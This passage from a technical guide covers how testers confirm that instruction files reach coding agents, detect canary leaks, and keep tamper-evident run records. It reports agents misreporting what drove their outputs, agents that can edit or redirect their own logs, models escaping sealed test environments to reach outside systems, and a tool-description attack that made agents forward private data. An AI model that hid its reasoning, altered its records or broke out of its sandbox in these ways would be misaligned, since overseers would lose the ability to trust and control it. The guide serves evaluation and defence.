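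The launch command is the same as for a scored run, except that the prompt is "Reply with the word ready." This gives the agent no reason to open a file, so any string in the recorded requests probably arrived automatically. The next command counts the requests that contain each string:

```bash
while IFS=$'\t' read -r name s; do
  echo "$name $(grep -cF "$s" requests.jsonl)"
done < "$RUN/keys.tsv"
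```

A passing probe would print this:

```text
positive-skill 1
personal-skill 0
user-file 0
project-file 0
```

If the first count is also zero, the tester has to find out why before relying on the other three. The skill may have failed to load, or the harness may not put skill descriptions in the prompt in this mode.

### Ways of detecting a canary

| Method | What a hit shows | Why a leak can go unnoticed |
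|---|---|---|
| Searching the captured requests | The harness sent the string to the provider | A script used the file without printing the string, or the log is incomplete |
| Searching the transcript | The string appeared in a tool result or a reply | Many transcripts omit the opening prompt |
| Asking the model | The model had access to the string | The model denies having it or doesn't recall it |
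| Watching for a prescribed behaviour | The planted instruction probably influenced the agent | The agent received the instruction and ignored it |

The captured requests are the best place to search, because they include the opening prompt and the tool results that the harness sends back to the model. An exact search is enough for most leaks, but it misses a string that a command has altered. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), which tests whether models reveal planted secrets, removes everything except letters and digits from the output before searching it. It also decodes base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters.

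The transcript is still useful when the tester can't capture requests. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security* describes searching nine output channels for canary strings. For tasks with several sessions, the evaluator also records the session in which each string first appeared, which helps trace a leak through memory.

A tester can watch for a behaviour by planting an instruction with a visible result. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a method that pairs a random marker in a document with an instruction to insert a set sequence into the answer if the marker is present. The sequence can be an emoji, a punctuation pattern or a signature-like string. For a skill file, the tester could write, "End your final message with the code 4be19d70c2a6f538." The code in the answer is good evidence that the agent received the skill, provided it didn't get the code from another source.

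A canary string's absence shows much less than its presence. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context that the model reads, not configuration that the harness enforces, so an agent may receive the file and not follow it. Anthropic says this is more likely when the wording is vague, files conflict or the file is long. If the `/context` breakdown lists the file, a missing behaviour is probably due to how the instruction is written.

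Ordinary behaviours can also serve as evidence, but the tester has to know how often they occur anyway, which isn't necessary with a random string. An agent may choose the option that matches a secret only because it is first on the page, so *AgentTell* (2026), a study of information leaks in browser agents, compares sessions in which the agent has read the secret with "cold" sessions in which it hasn't. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses meaningful properties, such as a topic or a page layout, as canaries and estimates how common each is from 500 ordinary items.

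In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of model and harness on real programming tasks, with and without instruction files. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This is strong evidence that the instructions reached them, even though the files did not significantly raise the share of tasks the agents solved.

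### Why a model's denial is weak evidence

If a model repeats sixteen random digits exactly, it must have had access to them. mkxultra used this method in March 2026 with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in *Does How You Feed Context to an LLM Agent Change What It Remembers?* Each agent loaded about 50,000 tokens of project documents containing 19 strings. mkxultra then removed the strings or deleted the files, resumed the session and asked the agent to list all the strings.

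Claude and Codex listed all 19 strings whether the documents arrived as command output, one file or five files. Gemini listed only 14 from the command output because its tool had cut 56,330 characters from the middle, including the other five strings. Gemini still answered all seven questions about the documents correctly, so those questions alone would not have revealed the loss. It also gave the correct total of 19, presumably because the strings were numbered, which is a reason not to number them. With one run per condition, the experiment can't show how often this happens.

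A model that denies having seen a string may still have received it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the private reasoning of three models. One insertion was an instruction, with a reason, to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The models usually complied but often gave an unrelated explanation when asked why Einstein was missing.

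How often a model admitted the real reason depended on the model and the text. The rates were 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% when the reason was openly hateful, and 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% when it was plausible. Hao and colleagues asked for an explanation rather than a string, so these are not error rates for canary questions. They also put the text in the model's reasoning. In a small comparison, models given the same text in the user's prompt did attribute the omission to the user.

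A test by Anthropic is closer to an ordinary leak, because the text was in the prompt. The researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question and checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that in earlier tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints as little as 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a tester can't assume that a model's denial is true.

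LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* tests whether information passes between an agent's sessions, using different detection methods for memory and files. The memory test gives the agent a secret in one session and asks for it in the next, and a second model judges whether the reply reveals any knowledge of the secret. The file test has the agent write a unique string to a file, confirms from the tool result that the write succeeded, and asks a new session to read the file. It then searches every tool result for the string.

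In one of LatticeFlow's sample results, the memory test passes based on the agent's own statement that it had no access to previous conversations, but the file test fails because a read command in a later session returned the string from an earlier one. The sample uses placeholder identifiers, so it illustrates a possible outcome and does not measure how often Anthropic's managed agents leak.

An agent can also pass the file test by refusing to look for the file, because LatticeFlow's published scoring requires only that no tool call return the string. If the log shows no attempt to read the right path, the tester should record no result.

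### Automatic loading or a file the agent opened

If a string appears in the first request that contains the task, before any tool call, the harness loaded it. If it first appears in the result of a command such as `cat CLAUDE.md`, the agent opened the file itself. Stopping automatic loading requires a different switch or configuration directory, while a file the agent can open has to be removed or made unreadable.

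A string that appears later in the run is harder to classify, because Claude Code can load files such as a subfolder's `CLAUDE.md` partway through without the agent asking for them. The tester can check whether a tool call named the file or printed the contents of its folder, and compare the time the string appeared with the log from the `InstructionsLoaded` hook.

An agent can receive an instruction file in its prompt and also read it with a tool in the same run. Gloaguen and colleagues saw GPT-5.1 mini search for instruction files and read them, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put them in the prompt. A search of tool results alone would suggest that the agent had to find the files itself.

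The test design can also remove the ambiguity. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) deleted `AGENTS.md` from the working folder in every condition and supplied its text in the prompt when the design called for it, so the agent could receive the file's text only through the prompt.

### Measuring the check with seeded leaks

A seeded leak is one that the tester makes on purpose in a trial run to confirm that the check catches it. A positive canary tests only the route by which it arrives, so it can't fully replace a seeded leak. For example, finding the string in a skill description shows that the search works on the opening prompt, but not that it would catch a memory note the agent opens halfway through the run.

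To check automatic loading, the tester can repeat the date-parser probe without `--bare`. The personal skill and both `CLAUDE.md` files should now load, so every count should be above zero. If `personal-skill` stays at zero, its earlier zero was not evidence of isolation, and the decoy may have been in the wrong folder. A single seeded run is usually enough for this kind of leak because the harness follows the same rule each time.

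Leaks through the agent's own actions vary more. The tester can put a reference solution containing a canary in the container and tell the agent to use it, so that every run has a known leak. The check's sensitivity is the share of these runs it catches. It can miss a leak if the agent prints only part of the file or copies it with a script that displays nothing.

If the check catches 18 of 20 seeded leaks, its estimated sensitivity is 0.9, but with only 20 runs the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.72. Even if it catches all 20, the lower bound is only 0.86. The estimate may also be too high because an agent instructed to open the file may do so more conspicuously than one that finds it by chance.

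### What a series of clean runs can show

Suppose a leak affects each run independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the check has sensitivity s, a run produces a hit with probability s × p, so the tester divides the bound by s.

| Clean runs | Upper bound, sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
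|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.5% | 27.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Only runs that pass belong in n. A run in which neither canary appears provides no information about the leak rate.

If all 60 baseline runs pass and the sensitivity is 0.9, up to 5.4% of baseline runs could still receive the skill file. If the treated arm has no failures, the earlier leak formula shows that a leak rate of 5.4% would make the true 20-point effect appear as about 18.9 points. That loss is small compared with the random error in a test of this size. Using the lower bound of 0.72 for the sensitivity raises the possible leak rate to about 6.8%, which makes little practical difference.

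This calculation suits intermittent leaks, such as a connector that sometimes fails to load or an agent that occasionally searches a parent folder. It does not work when notes build up in a shared memory folder, because each run then changes the risk for the next. It is also of little use for assessing a fixed error in the set-up.

Suppose only one of two test machines has an instruction file in a parent folder, and every run on that machine loads it. Sixty clean runs on the other machine would give an upper bound of 4.9% on the contamination rate, but a whole batch on the first machine could still be contaminated. One probe on the first machine with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a 90% chance of revealing the error, and two such probes have a 99% chance if their misses are independent.

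The tester should run at least one probe for every combination of arm, machine, account and harness version. For example, two arms on two machines with the same account and version need at least four probes. Repeating the probes at the end of the series can reveal a change that happened during it, such as an automatic update.

### Scored runs or separate probe runs

Planted strings can change what an agent does. A strange code in an instruction file may make the agent suspect a test, and an instruction to print the code gives it extra work. An agent exploring the repository may also read a decoy `CLAUDE.md` that would not otherwise exist. Decoy files and instructions that prescribe behaviour therefore belong in probe runs separate from the evaluation.

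A probe can't show what an agent did in a different run. If an agent finds the reference solution, only the record of that run can reveal it. The tester should leave negative canaries in the hidden tests, the reference solution and other files the agent shouldn't be able to reach. The agent never sees these strings in a clean run, so they can't influence it. If one appears in the requests, the score is already unreliable.

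For the treatment, the least intrusive option is to search for a distinctive phrase already in the skill file. The tester should first confirm that the phrase never appears in baseline requests. If the file has no such phrase, adding a short reference number that looks like ordinary project text is probably harmless. The tester can check by comparing a few trial runs with and without the number, though so few runs will reveal only a large effect.

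*AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, places a secret marker in a source that the agent must not use and runs a paired control without the marker. The same approach works for a negative canary, because the control shows whether the string could have come from somewhere else.

### Undelivered treatments and treatments with no effect

A test can show no difference because the treatment doesn't work or because the agent never received it. Son, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the second case in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. Their system divides a question among several agents and stores their reasoning for later questions. They found that it had saved the reasoning correctly but never read it, so both arms ran without memory in all their earlier comparisons of "memory" with "no memory".

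Other differences between the arms had nevertheless produced apparent benefits. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the memory arm seemed to score 37 percentage points higher because the researchers had fixed the step that extracts the answer letter in only one arm. When both arms used the same step, the gap was 1 point.

Son and colleagues give four conditions for a valid comparison of this kind:

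- **The component ran.** The harness counts each use of the memory, and the run summary must show a number above zero.
- **The runs were independent.** Before a run, the tester searches the memory with the test questions. In one case, the memory already contained stored reasoning for all 100 questions.
- **Only the memory setting differed.** The tester compares the requests from the two arms, which should differ in exactly one field, and varies which arm runs first.
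- **The effect is larger than the noise.** The tester estimates the noise by repeating whole runs, because resampling the questions within one run had understated it by half.

They also send one query with memory on and one with it off. Stored reasoning must appear in the first and be absent from the second, as with positive and negative canaries. Checking only for its absence would not be enough, because an unconfigured memory store also returns nothing.

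The corrected comparison covered eight datasets, with about 100 questions per arm in each. Memory changed accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.1 to 4.6). However, the memory could return something for only 24% of the questions in the six datasets where this was analysed. A canary would have shown that the system could read its memory, but not how often the memory had anything to return for a question.

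The comparison had another weakness, which canaries could not detect. The memory arm ran first in all eight pairs, and the other arm had more failed questions (23 against 7). Son and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the setting, the order or the time of day caused the difference.

In an experiment by wshoffner.dev, the delivery check confirmed that the documentation files existed, but not that the agent received them. Before the runs, a scanner that grades repositories gave the version with added documentation 95 points out of 100 and the version without it 66. Yet in tests where the agent fetched files from a server, the 70 logged requests were for 39 directory listings and 31 source files, and none were for the documentation. The prompt had used a directory listing as its example, which may have steered the agent away from the documentation.

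Khatri's July 2026 study also found almost no difference between its test conditions. It covers 288 scored runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI on tasks from three repositories. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with the file's full text in its prompt. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it.

Claude's behaviour gives some evidence that it received and used the text. One repository's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite there 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times in a third condition where it could open wiki pages when it needed them. Khatri noticed this pattern after the experiment, and with only four tasks in the paired comparison, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Codex made about 32 tool calls per run in every condition, which gives no similar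 evidence that it used the text.

Khatri did 36 more runs on two tasks that agents had come close to solving, to test whether the files had no effect. Agents that consistently failed a task never passed it with the real instruction file. The failures would also have continued if the file had never arrived, so this result can't distinguish an ineffective file from an undelivered one. Finding a string from the file in the captured requests would show directly that the file was delivered.

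Even with delivery confirmed, the data would rule out only a large effect. Khatri estimates a difference of less than 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but the study had too few tasks to establish those limits firmly. Based on Khatri's simulation, reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks, and repeating the same 17 tasks more often would help much less than adding new ones.

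## Saving records that let others check or repeat a run

Searching a run's requests for a canary string can show whether the run received the skill file, but only if someone has kept the requests. The tester should save the raw records, including the requests, as well as the results of the checks, because a colleague who doubts a result months later may ask questions that the tester didn't foresee.

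### What to save

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every evaluation. The last column of the table compares its default log with the records a tester needs. This comparison is based mainly on the fields listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* as of November 2026. An image digest is a hash that identifies the exact contents of a container image.

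| Record | Question it answers later | In an Inspect log by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | What did the tester ask for, and with which options? | Task, arguments and settings |
| Harness version | Which loading rules applied? | Package versions, but no field for a harness inside the container |
| Model name in the responses | Which model did the work? | Model name and any fallback models |
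| Container image digest | Which tools and libraries did the agent have? | Container type and configuration file, but no digest field |
| Configuration hashes before and after | Did the run start clean, and did the agent leave anything behind? | No |
| Startup report | Which tools, servers and skills did the harness load? | No separate field |
| Canary results | Did the treatment arrive, and did anything leak? | Only if the tester adds them |
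| Full event stream | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Yes, but with long command output cut |
| Requests | What text did the model receive? | Messages, tools and settings for each call, but only some raw requests |
| File changes | What did the agent produce or alter? | No complete list |
| Exit code | Did the run finish, crash or reach a limit? | Yes, as a status with errors and limits |
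| Scorer version | Which rules turned the output into a pass or a fail? | Scorer name and arguments, and the git commit |

Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The option `--log-model-api` saves them for every call, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Inspect also cuts the recorded output of a container command to 100 lines, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. Claude Code's event stream can be longer, so a tester who runs Claude Code as an ordinary container command in Inspect should save the stream to a separate file.

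A git commit identifies the scorer only if the tester ran exactly that version, so Inspect also records whether the folder had uncommitted changes. If it did, the tester needs to save those changes too.

The launch script for the date parser already saves most of these records. Three additions cover the exit code, the image and the finished repository:

```bash
echo "$?" > "$RUN/exit.txt"
docker image inspect -f '{{.Id}}' agent-eval > "$RUN/image.txt"
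tar -C "$RUN" -czf "$RUN/repo-after.tgz" repo
```

The first line has to come directly after the `docker run` command, because `$?` holds only the most recent command's exit code. A code of 125 means Docker itself failed, so the agent probably never started. The image's identifier is enough to recognise the image but not to rebuild it, so the tester should also keep a copy made with `docker save`.

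The tester can list the agent's changes by unpacking the archive next to a clean copy and comparing the two with `diff -r --no-dereference`. Running git in the finished folder is risky outside a container because the agent may have changed the repository's git settings, some of which make git start other programs.

### A manifest for one run

A run manifest is a file saved with each run that lists the run's versions, settings, file hashes and check results. This invented example is for the 37th run of the series, which is in the treated arm and uses the recording relay. It shortens every hash to eight digits, but a real manifest should include the full hashes.

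```json
{
  "run": "run-k3Vt9QxZ",
  "arm": "with-skill",
  "position_in_series": 37,
  "machine": "eval-host-1",
  "started": "2026-11-23T09:14:02Z",
  "ended": "2026-11-23T09:21:47Z",
  "command": [
    "claude", "--bare",
    "-p", "Fix the failing date parser in this repository.",
    "--model", "claude-opus-5-5",
    "--add-dir", "/work/pack",
    "--strict-mcp-config", "--mcp-config", "{\"mcpServers\":{}}",
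    "--dangerously-skip-permissions",
    "--output-format", "stream-json", "--verbose"
  ],
  "environment": {
    "HOME": "/home/agent",
    "CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR": "/home/agent/.claude",
    "LANG": "C.UTF-8",
    "HTTPS_PROXY": "http://proxy:3128",
    "ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL": "http://api:8080",
    "ANTHROPIC_API_KEY": "set, value not saved"
  },
  "harness": "Claude Code 2.1.309",
  "model": {
    "requested": "claude-opus-5-5",
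    "in_responses": {"claude-opus-5-5": 23}
  },
  "image": "5e0b71c4",
  "repository": {"source": "8c1fa0d2", "snapshot": "b7730e19"},
  "skill_folder": "90af3d6b",
  "home": {
    "before": "41d9c6aa",
    "after": "e2087f35",
    "unexpected_files": []
  },
  "checks": {
    "boundaries": "pass",
    "startup_report": "pass",
    "first_request_tokens": 6905,
    "first_request_hash": "c07e52b8",
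    "requests_containing": {
      "skill_description": 23,
      "skill_body": 19,
      "hidden_tests": 0,
      "reference_solution": 0
    },
    "probe_run": "run-Hw81mLpe"
  },
  "exit_code": 0,
  "score": {
    "result": "pass",
    "scorer_commit": "d15c8e07",
    "test_files": "6b42f9a3",
    "scorer_image": "f3309bd8"
  },
  "files": {
    "stream.jsonl": "a8e6104c",
    "requests.jsonl": "17bd52f0",
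    "container-changes.txt": "cc904e1b",
    "repo-after.tgz": "2f7ad835"
  }
}
```

The two hashes under `home` come from the file lists made before and after the run. The skill's description is in all 23 requests, but its body is only in the last 19 because the agent opened the skill in its fourth step, and every later request repeats the conversation so far.

The provider supplies the model name in a response, so the name can't prove which model produced the text, but it can reveal a substitution. In October 2026, Inspect began calculating costs from the model that served a request, which can differ from the one requested, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*. Since that release, Inspect has also logged the provider's identifier for each request, even when it doesn't log the raw call. Testers can quote that identifier when they ask the provider about a particular call.

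### Grouping runs by what the model received

The `arm` field records what the tester intended. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) gives a procedure for checking such labels against the text that reached the model. Ahmed and Abbas applied it to their own earlier security experiment, which tested whether misleading tool descriptions could make an agent forward private data. That experiment included 10,200 runs, using four small open models and simulated tools.

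The procedure has seven steps:

1. Hash the task text together with the expected sequence of tool calls and the execution plan. Runs with the same hash share one stimulus, whatever their task numbers.
2. Collect the hashes of everything delivered with the task, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved documents and any defensive instructions.
3. Hash the exact messages to the model and combine this hash with those from the first two steps. The result identifies a "semantic request", meaning the same content regardless of the model.
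4. Add the hash of the serialised request (the exact bytes sent), the model's version and the template that turned the messages into model input. The result identifies a "model-bound request".
5. Group all runs that share a model-bound request. Stop with an error if any component is missing, or if runs in a group differ in their requests, actions or results.
6. For each part of the treatment, compare the delivered hash with the hash of the intended file. Record any part that never arrived.
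7. Attach the treatment labels only after the groups are fixed, and check that every comparison contains one request from each condition.

The 10,200 runs used only 180 distinct model-bound requests. Combining 15 stimuli with three versions of the tool descriptions gave 45 semantic requests, and each of these went to four models. Each model-bound request was run between 11 and 162 times, with identical results every time because the models always chose the most likely next token. The repeats therefore confirmed that the program was deterministic but added no evidence about the models' behaviour.

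The procedure also revealed that some treatments were labelled in the records but never applied. Ahmed and Abbas had planned to include attack texts from existing benchmarks, but the program left the retrieved content empty in every run. The defence labels had no effect either, as runs with different labels had identical prompts and outputs across 168 groups of duplicates. Only the two kinds of altered tool description had reached the models.

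The scores had to be checked separately from delivery. The original scorer used the treatment label to decide whether an attack had succeeded, so it counted the same authorised actions as harmless when the descriptions were clean and as an attack when they were altered. Ahmed and Abbas wrote a new scorer that uses only the agent's actions and permissions. Of the 70 cases first scored as successful or attempted attacks, it reclassified 58 as normal, authorised work.

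Three verified transfers of private data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained, all from the same model under altered descriptions. These events are real but too few to estimate how often the attack works. Another 84 of the 180 requests had no usable result, including all 45 from one model.

Two reviewers who didn't know the treatments agreed with each other on all 96 usable requests and with the new scorer on 92. Ahmed and Abbas designed the new scorer's rules after the experiment, and no outside group has checked them. The old scorer's dependence on the label is easier to establish, because changing only the label flips 31 of its "attack success" results.

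For the date parser, the tester can run the scorer without access to the arm's name and group the runs by their first request. If the first request of each run is in `first.json`, this command counts the distinct versions:

```bash
sha256sum /srv/runs/*/first.json | cut -c1-12 | sort | uniq -c
```

Suppose it prints:

```text
     57 3fa81b06d2e4
     63 c07e52b89a11
```

Before hashing the prompts, the tester should replace the date and other expected differences with fixed text. Grouping the runs by hash should then give two groups of 60, one for each arm. If the labels show that one group contains the 60 treated runs and three baseline runs, then three of the 60 baseline prompts, or 5%, included the skill's description.

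Unlike Ahmed and Abbas's models, Claude normally gives varying answers, so runs in the same group can have different outcomes. The 120 runs are separate observations, but they all use the same task, so even more repeats couldn't show that the skill helps with other tasks.

### The records that ArchEval keeps

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents design parts of computer hardware, with 20 challenges and eight simulators. Its monitor saves the prompts, tool calls, tool results, submitted files, file differences, build logs and timing of every session, along with the model's visible reasoning where available. Each log includes the challenge, the agent's configuration, the container image and the outcome.

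Many other tests would also benefit from recording the parser version and the visibility policy. The parser extracts the score from the simulator's output, so a new version could give the same design a different score. The visibility policy states which files the agent was allowed to see, which a reader needs to know to tell a leak from permitted access.

ArchEval also records why a submission failed, with separate codes for a failed build, a rejected design and a simulator timeout. These are more informative than a coding agent's exit code, which can be 0 whether the agent solves the task or gives up.

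Before scoring, a configuration checker compares the simulator image, workload, baseline and limits with the intended ones. Wang and colleagues' list of log fields doesn't include hashes of the requests or of the agent's configuration directory. The date-parser manifest has both, so it is better for finding an unwanted instruction file.

In ArchEval, three agents ran in one harness, but GPT-5.5 ran through Codex CLI, whose shell and file actions went to a different record. Wang and colleagues could count how often the three agents ran a simulator before their first submission (60%, 30% and 15% of runs in one setting), but left GPT-5.5 out of that analysis. GPT-5.5 had the best results in the hardest setting, yet the evidence about how it worked there and elsewhere comes partly from individual examples. A trial run with each harness would show whether they all produce the same kinds of record.

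### Re-scoring, replaying and running again

Re-scoring applies a scorer to saved output without running the agent again. It can show whether the published score follows from what the agent produced. Ahmed and Abbas could make their correction because they had kept the agents' actions as well as the labels. For the date parser, a checker unpacks `repo-after.tgz` in the scorer's container and runs the hidden tests. The result should be the same every time unless a test is unreliable or the scorer is a language model.

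With Inspect, the command `inspect score` does this for a saved log. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the command writes a new file by default and puts the new scores next to the old ones. A checker should use a recent version, because until a release on 31 October 2026 the command could import a scorer file named in the log. Importing a Python file runs its code, so scoring a stranger's log could run harmful code.

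Replaying a step means sending its saved request to the provider again and comparing the new response with the old one. This tests only one step at a time, because the next saved request already contains the original response and the results of its tool calls. The responses should be identical if the model weights are fixed and there is no random sampling, as in Ahmed and Abbas's experiment. But you can conclude very little from one different response from a hosted model such as Claude.

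To detect later changes at the provider, a tester can send the first request 100 times during the study and record how often the model chooses to open the skill. A checker can repeat this a year later. If the original share was about half, a change of about 14 percentage points or more is statistically significant. The checker can also compare the input-token counts. If the count for an identical request differs, the provider has changed how it processes the text or what it adds, but an equal count doesn't prove that the model is the same.

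The checker should make sure that replayed requests reach the model instead of a cache. A cached response always matches the recorded one, so it can't show how the current model would respond. Inspect can reuse earlier responses, but caching is off by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*.

Running the agent again tests whether the finding holds, but a single new run can't confirm or refute an old one. Two treated runs that each have a 60% chance of passing give the same result only 52% of the time. If the first test measured an effect of 20 points, an equally good repeat of all 120 runs could still measure anything from about −5 to 45 points through chance alone.

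Inspect's `export-config` command saves the settings from a log so that another evaluation can reuse them, but it can't restore a model that the provider has changed or withdrawn. If a new series of runs gives a different pass rate, the cause could be chance, the model or the environment. The checker should therefore rerun both arms, with and without the skill, in mixed order and compare the new effect with the old one. Comparing new treated runs with last year's baseline would mix the skill's effect with the effects of everything else that has changed since then.

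Once a provider withdraws a model, re-scoring is the only one of these checks that still works. A tester who needs others to repeat the agent's behaviour years later should include a model with downloadable weights and save a hash of the weights.

### Logs that someone can change

Claude Code's session transcript is in the agent's home directory, where the agent can edit or delete it. The tester should treat it as a second copy and rely on records made outside the container. The date parser's `stream.jsonl` is outside, but the harness and the agent's shell use the same account, so a command could in principle write false lines to the harness's output. An agent could send extra requests to the relay but couldn't remove earlier ones from the relay's log, so the tester should investigate any event that appears only in the stream.

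Bugs in the recording program can have the same effect as tampering. In late October 2026, UK AISI fixed a bug that let an agent's commands bypass Inspect's transcript. Another fix that month stopped logged messages from changing when the agent's program edited them in memory. The framework's version belongs in the manifest so that a reader can look up which bugs affected the run.

Collecting the files is also risky because an agent can replace a log in the container with a link to a protected file. A collection script with higher privileges may then read the protected file instead of the log. UK AISI tightened Inspect's file reading for this reason. The script should run with the agent's limited permissions and refuse to follow links.

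People change logs too, often for good reasons such as correcting a score. Inspect's editing functions keep the old value and can record who changed it and why. However, anyone who can write to the file can bypass those functions, and UK AISI warns that files in Hugging Face storage buckets can be overwritten. Evaluators can detect such changes if they hash each manifest when the run ends and send the hashes to a colleague or a storage service that doesn't allow changes. The manifest contains the hashes of the other files, so changes to those files can be detected as well. A file that matches its hash hasn't changed since the hash was made, but it may have been inaccurate to begin with.

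### Secrets in transcripts

If the agent reads a password file or prints its environment variables, as one of Dhuri's agents did, the secrets end up in the transcript, the event stream and every later request. Anthropic warns that a memory snapshot made with Claude Code's `/heapdump` command can also contain the process's credentials, and that neither the automatic clean-up nor `claude purge` deletes the snapshot.

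Using a disposable API key, as in the date-parser set-up, limits the damage if a saved record exposes it. The tester can also keep the original record under restricted access and publish a copy that replaces each secret with a label such as `[API-KEY-1]`. The manifest should give the hashes of both files and list the replacements. A label is better than a hash of the secret, because someone could guess a short password and check the guess against the hash.

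The search for secrets should cover encoded forms and file contents as well as known keys. If the tester redacts text that also contains a canary or an instruction file, outside readers can no longer check that text, so the public notes should state who can inspect the original.

### Deleted files and summaries

When Claude Code's 30-day clean-up deletes a transcript, it also deletes the session's scratchpad. A session in bare mode doesn't run this clean-up, but a later ordinary session that uses the same configuration directory can. Raising `cleanupPeriodDays` delays the deletion, but copying the transcript to the record folder as soon as the run ends is more reliable. The tester should also copy any useful files from the container's `/tmp` to that folder before `docker rm` deletes them.

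The `--no-session-persistence` option and the `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` variable each prevent Claude Code from writing a transcript. They are useful when the event stream and requests are already saved elsewhere, because skipping the transcript leaves one fewer copy of any secret. If the transcript is the only full record, the tester should check that neither is in use.

Summaries lose information that a later check may need. Inspect's summary of a run loads quickly because it omits the messages and events and shortens long text fields, but testers can't use it to find a leaked instruction. If Ahmed and Abbas had kept only their table of attack labels, they could not have found the 58 errors. The tester should keep the raw events and generate summaries from them with a saved script.

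The space that raw requests take up is a weak reason to discard them. Each request repeats the earlier conversation, so an uncompressed log grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, but most of it is duplicate text. UK AISI reports that storing repeated messages once and improving compression made typical agent logs about ten times smaller, with larger reductions for long tasks.

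## Finding leaks in finished runs and deciding what to repeat

A tester may learn of a leak only after the last run has ended. Suppose that two weeks after the 120 date-parser runs, a colleague mentions rebuilding the container image partway through the series. The new image has a copy of the skill file in `/opt/notes`. The boundary check didn't look in that folder, and the hash of the home directory doesn't cover it. Claude Code doesn't load the copy automatically, but an agent exploring the file system can open it.

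The tester now has to work out which runs used the faulty image, which agents read the copy and which results can stand.

### Searching for the leak's trace

The trace of a leak is whatever it would have left in the saved records. Here, the image's identifier shows which agents could have opened the copy. The folder's name or a phrase from the file, if it appears in the requests, shows which agents came across it:

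```bash
cd /srv/runs
grep -lxF "$BAD_IMAGE" */image.txt
grep -lF '/opt/notes' */requests.jsonl
grep -lF 'Resolve two-digit years' */requests.jsonl
```

The last search catches an agent that read the file without typing the folder's full path, for example by moving to `/opt` and running `cat notes/*`. The phrase must come from a single line and contain no quotation marks, because the request log encodes line breaks and quotation marks differently. Treated agents receive the phrase legitimately when they open the skill, so only matches in baseline runs indicate a leak. A match in a baseline run that used the correct image would point to another leak.

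The tester should mark every run that used the faulty image, even if the run's requests contain no match, because a script can use a file without printing it.

### False and missed matches

Searching for leaks by pattern can flag harmless text. The contamination scanner in *DreamBench-SWE* flagged strings such as `arity=2` and `1-based`, which also occurred in material the agents were allowed to see. A narrower filter, which required both a hidden path and signs that a file had been read, found no agent that had opened the hidden files.

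Missed matches are harder to notice. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for runs in which a model had refused part of a cybersecurity task. The keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few, but reading transcripts by hand found clear refusals with no obvious keyword. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. If the leak contains answers, those runs are a good place to look for missed cases.

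The tester should therefore read a sample of the matches and a separate sample of the runs without a match. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of transcripts needed. If a reader notices 80% of violations, finding none in about 75 transcripts is enough to rule out a violation rate above 5%. If a scanner catches only half the violations, about 120 transcripts are needed. Both numbers agree with the earlier formula for a series of clean runs.

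Mohl and colleagues also used language models to scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw, including access to answers. The scanners found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, some of which a person reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some cases, and their accuracy varied between benchmarks and models. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled the final test set, so the labels may share some of the scanners' mistakes. A model can help choose which transcripts to read, but if it finds no leak in a series, that is weak evidence that there was none.

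### Which transcripts to search

Even a good search pattern misses leaks in records that the tester forgot to include. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that looked for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

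The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed access was possible. Six of them, grouped into three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts had stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open without either company knowing.

Anthropic could do the review because it had kept the transcripts, and it identified the three incidents within a day of starting. It concluded that checking every network path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both companies could also have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

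In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, to its July count, bringing the total to seven runs. The July review had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

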